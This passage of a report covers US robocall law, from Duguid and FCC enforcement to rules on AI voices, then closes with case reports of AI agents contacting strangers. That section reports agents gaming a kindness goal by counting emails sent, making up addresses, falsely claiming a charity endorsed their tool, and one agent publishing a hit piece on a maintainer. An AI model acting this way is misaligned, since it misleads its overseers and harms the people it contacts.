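The U.S. Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) ended the split. Facebook texted users when someone logged in to their account from a new device. Noah Duguid, who had no Facebook account, kept getting these texts, couldn't make them stop, and sued. All nine justices sided with Facebook, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion held that equipment is an autodialer only if it can use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce phone numbers. Her reasons were mostly grammatical, but she added that Congress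 had worried about machines that dialed emergency lines at random or tied up all of a business's consecutive numbers, and that Duguid's reading would have covered virtually every modern cellphone.

Duguid answered that number generators were a "senescent technology," so the narrow reading would soon leave the rule with little to regulate. The Court replied that it could not rewrite the act to suit modern equipment. Plaintiffs then argued that a dialer qualifies if it uses a generator to choose the order in which it calls a list. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), holding that the generator must produce the telephone numbers themselves.

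The Court probably read the statute correctly, but the result is still odd, because Congress took fifteen years to regulate autodialers and its wording fitted the industry for only about ten years after that.

The act's ban on an "artificial or prerecorded voice" has lasted better. The caller's equipment doesn't matter, so a plaintiff has to prove only what kind of voice was on the call. *Duguid* didn't affect the ban, and in 2024 the FCC could apply it to AI-generated voices without any change to its wording.

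The ban also has limits. In *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (January 2026), the Ninth Circuit ruled on a political sender's text containing a video that the recipient had to press to play. According to Mondaq's summary, the judges accepted that a text is a "call" but held that the ban covers only how a caller makes or initiates it. *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents "Choose to Listen" Exemption* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief on the other side, describes the distinction as the judges' own invention.

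An AI agent that texts people on a list uses neither a number generator nor a voice, so it would probably fall outside both rules.

### Who sues and whom they reach

People who receive illegal calls can sue under the act for $500 per call without showing any loss, and a judge can raise that to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. To sue over violations of the Do Not Call rules, a person must have received more than one call from the same company within twelve months. Senator Ernest Hollings, who sponsored the 1991 act, expected people to bring these claims in small claims court without a lawyer.

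Lawyers found they could combine thousands of small claims into a class action. Thomas Krakauer, whose number was on the Do Not Call list, sued Dish Network over calls from one of its dealers. A jury awarded $400 for each of 51,119 calls to class members, and the judge tripled the award to about $61 million. Other plaintiffs treat the calls as a source of income. Melody Stoops bought at least 35 cellphones, chose Florida numbers because she expected debt collectors to call them, and sued when they called. A federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed her case against Wells Fargo in 2016.

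Businesses complain that such suits punish companies that are easy to find while fraudsters escape. Waguespack (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, told a House subcommittee that legitimate companies support the fight against illegal calls and want the Justice Department to make it a priority. He also asked for new limits on TCPA lawsuits, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). At the same hearing, Winters (2025), of the Consumer Federation of America, replied in effect that companies that caused much of the problem had evaded responsibility for too long.

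The complaint is right about who gets sued, because a lawyer who is paid out of the winnings needs a defendant who has money and can be traced, which rules out a caller who hides behind a series of rented numbers. *Duguid* also shows how large the damages could be. At $500 each, a million security alerts sent to the wrong people would have cost Facebook $500 million. But traceable companies make illegal calls too, as Dish's dealer did, and fear of these suits may be one reason most of them don't. The Court's decision has since removed the type of claim that businesses had most reason to resent.

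### Fines, and how much of them the government collected

Between 2003 and 2025 the FTC filed 173 lawsuits over unwanted calls, against 570 companies and 449 individuals, and collected nearly $400 million. That is about $18 million a year, roughly what lawful businesses paid in fees for access to the Do Not Call list in fiscal 2025. The FTC announced its 105th case in 2013 and brought only about 68 more in the next twelve years, when illegal calls were far more common. Some of the later cases were probably harder, since they targeted telephone companies and makers of dialing software.

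Agencies and courts impose much larger sums than they collect. The figures up to early 2019 come from a Wall Street Journal report that Fox News republished. The newspaper got the FCC's collection figures through a records request and the FTC's totals from Ian Barlow, who coordinated that agency's Do Not Call program. The 2024 figures come from the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025).

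| Agency and period | Imposed or sought | Collected |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2004 to early 2019 | $1.5 billion | $121 million (8%) |
| FCC, 2015 to early 2019 | $208.4 million | $6,790 (0.003%) |
| FCC, 2024 | $6 million | Nothing |

The FTC does better partly because its cases go through the courts, which can order a defendant to pay. Its total also includes refunds it sought for fraud victims, and defendants have often spent the money by the time a case ends. Nearly half of what it has collected since 2019 may have come from Dish, a wealthy defendant that agreed in 2020 to pay the federal government $126 million. Courts can also ban people from telemarketing, which these dollar figures don't reflect.

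The FCC can't force a caller to pay a fine on its own. It sends the caller a notice, considers the reply and issues an order stating the penalty. If the caller ignores the order, only the Justice Department can sue for the money. The department has five years to sue but doesn't have to, and if it does, it must prove the case from scratch before a jury.

After the FCC fined AT&T and Verizon a total of about $104 million for mishandling customers' location data, the companies argued that its procedure violated their right to a jury trial. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the procedure by 8 votes to 1, reasoning that the FCC's orders do not oblige anyone to pay. An unpaid fine accrues no interest, and the FCC may not hold it against the company in other proceedings. Robocallers were already mostly refusing to pay and waiting for a trial, and the Congressional Research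 Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that more companies may now do the same.

By the end of 2024 the FCC had sent the Justice Department ten unpaid orders against robocallers and spoofers, totaling roughly $900 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) found that the department had actively pursued two of the first nine. Often it could not find the callers or thought other cases more important. In 2024 the department "recovered" $9.9 million from an Idaho man, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the FCC reported that the government had collected nothing that year. Both can be true if the department won a judgment and the man didn't pay. Also in 2024, a company accepted a $10 million penalty, which the government suspended because the company had no money. The five-year deadline for suing has passed on the four orders the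 FCC issued in 2018 and 2020, so the department can no longer bring a case it has not already filed.

An FCC spokesman told the Journal that fines punish bad conduct and deter more of it. Margot Saunders of the National Consumer Law Center called public enforcement "a joke" because there were so many calls and callers. The figures mostly support her. The FTC has collected about $40 million a year since early 2019. YouMail's estimates suggest that Americans get roughly 25 billion unwanted robocalls a year, so the FTC has collected an average of about 0.16 cents per call. That would add less than a fifth to the cost of a cheap recorded call. The average for robocalls alone would be lower, because some of the money came from cases about live calls.

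Cutting off a telephone company is a penalty that takes effect without anyone having to collect a fine. In 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,300 companies from its register of those with a plan against robocalls, which in effect disconnected them from the American network. It is unclear how many calls those companies had been carrying, and a caller whose company is cut off can open an account with another.

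### Free speech and political calls

In September 2003 a judge in Colorado blocked the Do Not Call list on free-speech grounds because it stopped sales calls but not charity calls. The Tenth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Mainstream Marketing Services v. FTC* (2004). The government may restrict advertising if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and is not much broader than necessary. The court thought protecting privacy at home and preventing fraud met this test, and that the FTC could reasonably start with sales calls because they caused most of the problems. The list was also easier to uphold because each household chose whether to join it.

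Courts are much stricter with laws that single out political speech. South Carolina banned commercial and political recorded calls but allowed others, and prosecutors charged Robert Cahaly, a political consultant, under the law. In *Cahaly v. LaRosa* (2015) the Fourth Circuit struck down the ban because it depended on what the recording was about.

Congress created a similar problem the same year when it let callers use autodialers and recordings to collect debts owed to the federal government. The American Association of Political Consultants, whose members wanted to make automated political calls to cellphones, argued that this exemption favored one kind of speech and that the whole ban should therefore be struck down. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), six Supreme Court justices agreed that the exemption was unconstitutional, but seven voted to remove only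 the exemption, so the consultants still needed consent to make the calls.

So political callers still face some restrictions. They need consent to play a recording to a cellphone but not to a landline, because the FCC exempted noncommercial recordings played to landlines from the 1991 act's consent requirement. In 2020 it capped these at three calls in thirty days. Political callers can ignore the Do Not Call list. Since *Duguid*, they have also been able to text people from voter lists without consent, as long as their software doesn't generate the numbers.

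These rules benefit politicians, but they also have a legal explanation. The Tenth Circuit upheld the Do Not Call list under the lenient test that applies to advertising. Adding political calls would invite a stricter test, which could put the whole list at risk.

### Rulings since 2024

The FTC's practice of suing companies that carry illegal calls failed in *United States of America v. Stratics Networks Inc* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California. Stratics offered "ringless voicemail," which puts a recording in someone's voicemail without giving them a chance to answer. It had delivered more than 23 million pitches for a debt-relief company in about four months. Stratics argued that it was also covered by Section 230, the law that protects internet services from liability for what their users say.

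The judge agreed. The FTC's rules apply only to sales calls, so Stratics could not have known which recordings were illegal without listening to them. When she asked the government for another way to tell, it did not offer one. She contrasted this with the TCPA, which forbids certain calls regardless of their content, so Section 230 gives no protection against claims under it. The claims against the debt-relief company went ahead. Goldman, a law professor, said in *"Ringless Voicemail" Vendor Wins Section 230 Defense Against FTC* that Section 230 wouldn't apply if the right comparison were to a business that delivers messages offline. Other judges don't have to follow the ruling, but if enough of them did, the FTC would lose one of its more promising methods.

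In January 2025, the Eleventh Circuit struck down an FCC rule that would have required people to consent to automated sales calls from one seller at a time. The ruling, *Insurance Marketing Coalition v. FCC*, came three days before the rule was due to take effect. The FCC had adopted the rule in late 2023 in response to websites that the FTC calls "consent farms," which offer prizes or job leads and get visitors to agree, usually without noticing, to calls from dozens or even hundreds of companies. The act requires only "prior express consent," which the court said a person can give to several companies at once. The FTC's rules still require each company that makes recorded sales calls to get consent itself.

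Later that year the Supreme Court reduced the FCC's influence over private lawsuits. After a chiropractic practice sued the medical supplier McKesson over unwanted faxes, the FCC decided that the act did not cover faxes received through online services. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) the Court held 6–3 that trial judges do not have to accept the FCC's interpretation. The ruling helped the plaintiff, but it also lets judges reject FCC interpretations that protect people who receive calls.

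One of those is the FCC's view, held since 2003, that a text message is a call. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that texts are not "telephone calls" in private lawsuits over the Do Not Call list. WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) describes this as a potentially significant defense for businesses. Within the Seventh Circuit (Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin), someone who gets unwanted sales texts from software that works through a list may now have no federal claim, because the software is not an autodialer, the message has no voice, and the text is not a telephone call. State law may still help, and the FCC can presumably still act, since the ruling was about private suits.

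### Calls that never reach a court

These records cover only callers whom somebody identified. In Prasad and colleagues' honeypot, only 5.5% of the calls sorted into campaigns came from campaigns that FTC cases covered. Court records therefore can't show how many illegal calls there are, or whether the callers who were caught resemble the rest.

Court and enforcement records probably don't give a representative picture of illegal callers. Most robocalls, legal and illegal, appear to start in the United States, but the Congressional Research Service cites research suggesting that a large share of the illegal ones, and perhaps most, come from abroad. Defendants in American courts are more likely to be Americans with registered companies, or the telephone companies that let the calls in. The number of cases also depends on budgets and priorities, so the FTC's slower pace after 2013 is not evidence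 that callers were behaving better.

Court records also don't show the calls that companies decided not to make because they feared a lawsuit. If the $500 claims work mainly by deterring lawful businesses, the records leave out their biggest effect.

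## Rules for AI voices on the telephone, 2018 to 2026

At a conference in May 2018, Google played recordings of an assistant called Duplex telephoning a hair salon and a restaurant. Duplex paused and said "um" and "mm-hmm," and the staff who answered gave no sign of realizing they were talking to software. Within hours, critics objected that Google had built a machine to fool people, and within days the company promised that Duplex would identify itself. When Duplex reached the public later that year, it began its calls by saying it was an automated service. In 2019 Google told The New York Times that people in a call center started about a quarter of Duplex's calls.

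People objected to Duplex because they couldn't tell whether a person or a machine was calling, which was a new complaint. People who wrote to the FCC in 1978 knew when a machine was calling and disliked getting the call. Few people worried about the number of Duplex calls, because it called businesses that wanted bookings, one at a time and on behalf of a customer. No federal rule dealt with the new complaint, and the TCPA's limits on artificial voices cover homes, cellphones and a few sensitive lines such as hospital rooms, but not a salon's landline.

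California passed a bot disclosure law in September 2018, though its sponsor had introduced the bill in February, before Google announced Duplex. Since July 2019 the law has prohibited using a bot to deceive someone in California about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law. The law defines a bot as an automated online account, so it does not cover telephone calls, and the state has to show that the operator intended to mislead.

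A 1978 California law requires a live operator to ask permission before playing a recording on a telephone call. Since January 2025, an amendment has also required the operator to say if the recording uses an AI-generated voice. The amended law still refers to a prerecorded message, so it is unclear whether it covers an agent that generates its words during the call.

### The New Hampshire call

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It suggested they skip the primary and "save" their votes for November, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Voting in a primary does not affect anyone's right to vote in the general election. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who had nothing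 to do with the call.

State investigators traced the calls within about two weeks to a Texas company and to Lingo Telecom, the telephone company that had put them on the network. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's opponents, was behind them. He had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording with an AI voice tool, and he said the whole operation cost about $500. The state estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls, so each cost him roughly 2 to 10 cents.

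The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, and he said he would not pay. That was the FCC's total in fines for 2024, and it had collected none of it by the end of the year. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. It had signed the calls with an A, the highest grade under STIR/SHAKEN, without establishing that its customer had any right to the number.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national party had refused to recognize it, and that he had meant to warn the country about AI. A jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025. Juries don't give reasons, so the verdict could reflect either argument.

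The FCC based its fine on the federal ban on spoofing with intent to cause harm, and Lingo's payment was based on the rules for signing calls. None of these cases depended on whether an AI voice is "artificial," and a recording of a human impressionist could have broken the same laws.

### Why the FCC could answer in 18 days

On February 8, 2024, the FCC announced a unanimous ruling, effective immediately, that the TCPA's phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" covers AI-generated voices. By comparison, the agency had spent two years and nine months on Baer's petition before rejecting it in 1980.

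Because the ban in the 1991 act depends on the voice and not on the caller's equipment, the FCC could apply it to AI voices by interpreting existing law in a declaratory ruling. A new rule would have required a published proposal and a comment period. People who received illegal AI calls could already sue, and so could state attorneys general.

The FCC had already opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023. According to BABL AI's *FCC Proposes Making AI-Generated Voice Robocalls Illegal*, 26 state attorneys general urged the agency in early January to treat AI voices as artificial under existing law. The agency was already heading toward that decision, and the New Hampshire call probably brought it forward by some weeks or months.

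AI robocalls remain legal with consent, so headlines announcing that the FCC had made them illegal were exaggerated. Noncommercial recordings to landlines don't need consent, so a political call like Kramer's would still have complied with the consent rule if it had come from a genuine number and gone to a landline.

The ruling has two weak points. Since the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in the McKesson fax case, trial judges no longer have to accept the FCC's reading of the act. Also, the act's rule for calls to homes concerns an artificial voice used "to deliver a message," and a company could argue that an agent that asks questions and listens to the answers is not delivering one. Most judges would probably reject that argument, because the agent's half of a sales conversation is still a sales message. The rule for calls to cellphones does not contain the phrase.

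### The 2024 proposal on AI-generated calls

In August 2024 the FCC went further and proposed rules written for AI. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) would define an AI-generated call as an outbound call that uses machine learning or similar technology to produce a voice or text. It had three main parts:

- **Consent.** A company asking for permission to make artificial-voice calls would have to say clearly that this may include AI-generated calls.
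- **Disclosure during the call.** A caller using an AI voice would have to say so at the beginning of each call. Existing rules require a recorded or artificial call to identify the caller but not the technology.
- **Disability.** People with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make their own calls would be exempt from the consent and identification rules, provided the calls carry no advertising.

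The FCC also asked whether the disclosure at the start of a call should include a special tone or icon, and whether people should be able to refuse a company's AI calls while still accepting its ordinary recordings. It left out calls that customers make to companies, because the TCPA applies only to the party that places a call.

The proposal would have done little about AI-written text messages. Its disclosure rule for texts applied only to messages sent with an autodialer, so after *Duguid* an AI agent texting people from a customer list would not have had to disclose anything.

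Consumer groups thought the proposal covered too many calls. In *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers* (2024), the National Consumer Law Center and three other organizations sorted AI calls by how likely they are to mislead. They argued that a call giving the time of a medical appointment needs no extra consent or announcement, because a person chose the words and it makes no difference to the patient whether a human recorded them. They wanted the stricter rules to apply to interactive calls, in which the software asks and answers questions, and to calls that imitate a particular person, business or government office.

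NCLC's best example of the risk in interactive calls was debt collection. A borrower who thinks the collector is human may answer questions designed to find out how much they can pay, and the software may press some groups harder than others because of biases in its training data. It may also misstate the debt or the borrower's rights. Human collectors do these things too, but a borrower who knows a machine is talking can at least allow for its mistakes.

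The evidence on fraud was less relevant. NCLC cited a Georgia mother who heard a voice she believed was her kidnapped daughter's, and a Nationwide survey in which about a quarter of small-business owners said scammers using generative AI had targeted them in the past year. The survey figure is uncertain because people often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. More importantly, someone faking a kidnapping will not ask for consent or disclose that a voice is cloned. The disclosure rules would affect lawful companies such as debt collectors, banks and clinics, just as lawful sellers were the ones who obeyed the Do Not Call list.

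Drawing the line at interactive calls also gets harder as the software improves. A reminder call that lets the patient say "Can we make it Thursday?" is interactive by NCLC's definition, although few patients would feel deceived. NCLC would presumably consider that convenience worth the short announcement.

Businesses objected mainly that they might have to replace consent they already had. Banks and other large callers had spent years collecting permission for artificial or prerecorded calls, and the FCC acknowledged that they relied on it to place large numbers of calls every day. If the new wording applied to old permissions, they would have to ask millions of customers again or risk lawsuits at $500 a call. The FCC asked whether to exempt existing permissions, permanently or for a limited time. Many commenters also argued that simple informational calls should need no further consent,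 and NCLC agreed. The remaining, narrower dispute was over conversations in which the customer might mistake software for a person.

The consumer groups were much more hostile to another idea in the same document. The FCC had asked for information about technology that could detect AI calls and warn people, including systems that would run across a telephone company's whole network. NCLC vehemently opposed these network-wide systems, which would have to listen to everybody's calls.

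The comment period closed in October 2024, and the FCC has not adopted the rules. The *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), published in August, lists the proposal among the FCC's long-term actions, with the next step "Undetermined." That label is weak evidence that the proposal has stalled, because the agenda gives it to most long-term entries, including the main TCPA docket, where the FCC circulated a draft order the following month. Still, nearly two years of silence under a new administration suggests that the proposal is dormant. The entry also lists President Trump's January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI as relevant.

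### The request to let AI campaigners call cellphones

On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns on economic policy, asked the FCC to waive the consent rule for noncommercial political calls to cellphones. The waiver would apply to everyone making such calls and would cover recordings and artificial voices, including AI-generated ones. Four days later, the FCC published *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). Comments were due on October 5 and replies on October 19, fifteen days before the midterm elections.

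The petition would extend the existing landline rules to cellphones. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), each caller could call a number up to three times in any 30 days and would have to offer an automated way to opt out and keep its own do-not-call list. The Club for Growth said it wanted to use AI callers to reach more voters, including in other languages. It denied that such calls are robocalls, and its president, David McIntosh, described them as "a conversation with a voter."

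This denial and the consumer groups' argument both start from the fact that AI callers can respond. The Club for Growth can reasonably say that this removes one of the Senate committee's 1991 objections to recorded calls. But NCLC sees this ability as the main danger, because it makes the software easier to mistake for a person, and the petition did not depend on callers disclosing the AI.

McIntosh argued that the FCC already lets companies call cellphones without consent about package deliveries, bank accounts and doctors' appointments, and that political speech deserves at least as much protection. He has a point about consistency, but the exempted calls go to people who have ordered a package or opened an account, while a voter may never have heard of the committee calling. When the Supreme Court found in 2020 that Congress had favored one subject over others, it struck down the exemption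 for that subject and kept the ban, so a court that agreed with McIntosh might end the delivery exemption rather than extend it to political calls.

The opponents' strongest objection was to the limit of three calls. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, written for NCLC, pointed out that the limit applies to each caller separately, and there are many campaigns, committees and nonprofits. If 30 of them were active in a contested state, a voter could legally get 90 calls in a month. Callers would also have ten days to act on a request to stop, so anyone who asked on or after October 24 could have kept getting calls from the same group until election day.

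The price would deter few campaigns. At the list price of 7.5 cents for a one-minute AI conversation, talking to a million voters would cost $75,000. Even if the full cost were more than three times as high, a Senate campaign could afford it.

Opponents also warned of deception. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation." The waiver would have left the ban on harmful spoofing in force, so some of what Kramer did would have remained illegal. But it would have removed the consent rule that the FCC used against Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman. In 2020 they sent recorded calls to voters in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest or debt collection. The FCC fined them $5.1 million, or $4,500 for each of 1,141 calls to cellphones without consent. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy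 and Technology thought the waiver could weaken a major deterrent. Proving that a caller lacked consent is much easier than proving an intent to deceive.

The Associated Press reported that the FCC could rule on the petition as soon as late October. The petition was still pending on October 20, and on October 30, four days before the election, EPIC was still publicly urging the agency to deny it. The FCC apparently did not rule in time for AI callers to play much part in the midterms under a waiver. But the petition was not limited to that election, so a later approval would matter for future campaigns.

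In the same notice, the FCC asked for comments on a request in the opposite direction. Joe Shields wanted it to rule that a texting system is an autodialer if the human operator's only job is to click "send" on thousands of messages an hour. Callers adopted such systems partly so they could say a person sends each text. Shields is probably right that the clicking is a formality, but after *Duguid* that would not help him if the system works from a list.

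### State and European disclosure rules

No federal rule requires AI callers to disclose that they are AI, so whether they must do so depends on where the person called lives and, in some places, on what that person asks.

| Rule | In force | When an AI voice must be disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| California, bot law | July 2019 | Not on the telephone; online, if the bot would otherwise deceive someone about a sale or vote |
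| Utah | May 2024, narrowed May 2025 | When the customer clearly asks; at the start of some high-risk professional conversations |
| California, recorded calls | January 2025 | Before the recording plays, by a live operator |
| Maine | 2025 | When a reasonable consumer could take the software for a person |
| European Union, AI Act | August 2026 | At the latest when the conversation begins, unless it is obvious |
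| FCC proposal | Not adopted | At the beginning of every call that uses an AI voice |

The Utah law originally required licensed professionals, such as doctors, to disclose generative AI at the start of any spoken exchange. NCLC cited it to the FCC as a model. The next year the legislature confined the duty to high-risk conversations, such as those collecting health or financial data. A rule that applies only when someone asks is easy for businesses to follow but does little to protect people who never suspect they are talking to a machine. Sellers also have a reason to wait for the question, since experiments suggest that people buy less once they know a machine is calling.

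Federal officials have tried to override state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and rules about AI models differ from rules about telephone calls. The TCPA also expressly allows states to keep stricter rules for artificial-voice calls within their borders. General AI disclosure laws, such as Maine's, are therefore probably more vulnerable to a challenge than amendments to old telephone laws, such as California's.

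The European Union's AI Act puts the main duty to disclose AI on the company that supplies the system. Since August 2, 2026, suppliers have had to design any AI system that talks to people so that it tells them they are dealing with AI. A company that uses the system to produce a deepfake, such as an imitation of a real person's voice, must separately disclose that the audio is artificial. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The supplier's duty applies regardless of intent to mislead and covers American suppliers that sell in Europe. Putting the duty on suppliers makes sense for telephone agents, because a few firms can build the announcement into software that thousands of callers use. However, a caller who wants to hide the AI may be able to remove the announcement, and the rule has been in force for only four months.

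### Faster rules and pressure to relax them

The federal government took fifteen years to restrict autodialers. The FCC ruled on AI voices five years and nine months after Google demonstrated Duplex, and about a year after startups began selling conversational AI callers to businesses. The law applied sooner than either interval suggests, because the 1991 restriction was already in place when the products arrived. The intervals also make regulators look more active on AI itself than they have been. More than eight years after Duplex, no federal rule requires an AI caller to say that it is an AI.

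In October 2025, the FCC's three commissioners voted unanimously to propose simplifying or dropping several of the agency's older rules, as Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling* describes. One rule the agency might drop is its limit on abandoned calls, which dates from the 2003 fight over predictive dialers. The FTC's own 3% limit would still apply to the companies it covers.

In September 2026, the FCC circulated a draft order that would let a company apply a request to stop one type of informational robocall to that type only. It would also let the company choose the one method people may use to withdraw consent. A stricter 2024 rule, under which a single request would stop all of a company's robocalls that need consent, has never taken full effect. The FCC had postponed that requirement until January 2027 before circulating the draft.

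Business lobbying only partly explains the draft. Consumer groups agreed that someone who stops payment reminders may still want fraud alerts, and the FCC reported that nobody opposed changing the rule. NCLC wanted the change to require companies to also offer an automated way to stop everything. Under the draft, the FCC would allow the narrower requests now but only ask for comments on whether to require that option.

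Regulators can take a long time to restore a rule of this kind after relaxing it. The FCC's 1992 exemption for recorded sales calls to a company's own customers lasted until 2012.

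## Case reports of AI agents contacting strangers in writing

The best-documented cases of AI agents contacting strangers happened over email and in comments on software projects, which the FCC's rules on artificial voices don't cover. Most became public because a well-known recipient was annoyed and blogged about it.

### The AI Village thank-you emails

Sage, a nonprofit, runs an experiment called AI Village, in which AI agents built on several companies' models pursue goals that the organizers set. Each agent has a computer and an email account, and the agents talk in a shared chat. On December 22, 2025, the organizers told ten agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could that week. They said an act would count only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it, according to the project's own record, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025).

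Instead, the agents counted the emails they sent. By Christmas Day they had logged 157 acts, and the record includes one warm reply, from a Canadian chair-caning business. An AI model wrote the record's narrative, so some details may be wrong.

One of the emails went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) uses the project's logs to reconstruct how it was sent ("slop" is a common insult for careless AI output). An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a code change by Pike on GitHub, where many programmers share their work. Adding ".patch" to the page's address reveals the author's email. About six minutes later, the agent sent Pike six paragraphs of praise. Pike responded publicly with obscenities and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Guido van Rossum, who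 created the language Python, replied "Stop." Dan Abramov, another programmer, asked the agent to tell the whole village that spamming people isn't kindness.

On December 26 the organizers told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't written to them first. They soon also banned the agents from contributing code or comments on GitHub. The organizers acted quickly, but they had anticipated the problem. In November, Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* had described about 300 emails that the agents tried to send to charities and games journalists in two weeks. The agents made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anybody. After the charity Heifer International declined to use a tool the agents had built, the agents told other charities by email that Heifer had validated it.

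Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, conceded that the ban should probably have come then, though he thought the Christmas emails had wasted very little time. He is probably right about the time, because if 157 people spent a minute each, the total was under three hours. So the anger must have come mostly from something else. Willison's explanation is that a person should decide whether to contact a stranger. He thought Tekofsky's worry about false claims missed this, because an accurate email that no person had reviewed would have been just as objectionable.

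### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a charting library for Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved. Willison (2026) reported that the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The post ran to 1,100 words and, according to 404 Media, also accused him of "gatekeeping."

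The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run AI agents on their own machines. Its operator came forward anonymously about a week later, and The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* printed the account. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me." The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down."

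The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. After the criticism, the operator's only advice to the agent was to "act more professional." The agent published an apology but left the attack online. The operator kept the agent running for six more days, and the GitHub account became inactive after Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down.

### The reports that overwhelmed curl

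The free program curl transfers data between computers and has perhaps thirty billion installations. From 2019 the project paid for reports of security flaws, which led to 87 confirmed flaws and over $100,000 in rewards. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that in late 2024 people began sending in long, confident reports of flaws that AI models had made up. The share of reports that described real flaws fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025.

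People apparently submitted most of these AI-generated reports themselves, so this is a borderline case of AI outreach. It is still useful because Stenberg kept figures. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for at least half an hour, and sometimes up to three hours.

Stenberg tried several remedies before ending the rewards. LWN, a news site for open-source developers, reports that a form asking reporters to declare AI use worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. Stenberg decided against an entry fee because international payments are a nuisance to handle and a fee would discourage some people with real findings.

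The rewards stopped on January 31, 2026. Two weeks later Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, wrote that reports had fallen but some slop was still arriving. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg's April post, slop was no longer a problem from March, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and the share of reports that identified real flaws was back to 15 or 16%. Those figures mean that roughly six times as many real flaws were being reported as before.

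Stenberg doesn't credit the end of the rewards. Asked what the project had done, he replied from his account, bagder, that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed." HackerOne, which ran the reporting platform, had earlier found that comparable projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Node, saw no meaningful increase in reports over the same year. Money may have attracted the slop, but it can't be the whole reason curl got so much.

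Better reports did not reduce the curl team's work. By May the team was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to figures Willison quoted from Stenberg's post *The pressure* (2026). At the low end of Stenberg's estimate, seven reports a week take the team more than ten hours before anyone fixes anything, and some members have only about three hours a week for curl. The project then refused all security reports for July except those from customers with paid support contracts, as it announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026).

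The project needed a month off from the 2026 reports even though they were relevant and accurate. This suggests that unsolicited contact can still be a problem when it has those qualities.

### Agents looking for work

By late August 2026, agents from the startup iLands were emailing strangers to offer their services. According to Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines*, an iLands agent can have its own email address, research the public web and contact people, if its permissions allow it. The agents sought money to buy tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) reports that its writer got half a dozen offers of research help in two days. A Russian report, *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту* (Antipov, 2026), put the number of agents in the thousands. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes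 Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) described them as doing useless tasks and then begging for money.

Some of the emails were better than that suggests. On September 8, Kgomo got one from "Christopher," which said it was an AI agent. Christopher argued that a publishing tool called Caveat was competing with the wrong rival, offered a short memo, and ended politely with "no is a complete answer." Kgomo was still unsure how to treat the email, because it wasn't clear who would be responsible for the exchange if anyone replied.

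An AI agent emailed the security expert Bruce Schneier and described its instructions. According to the email in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026), its operator had given it a server, a digital wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It was not allowed to forge documents, use its operator's identity or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. It set up its own mail server. Schneier called the two emails "vaguely coherent."

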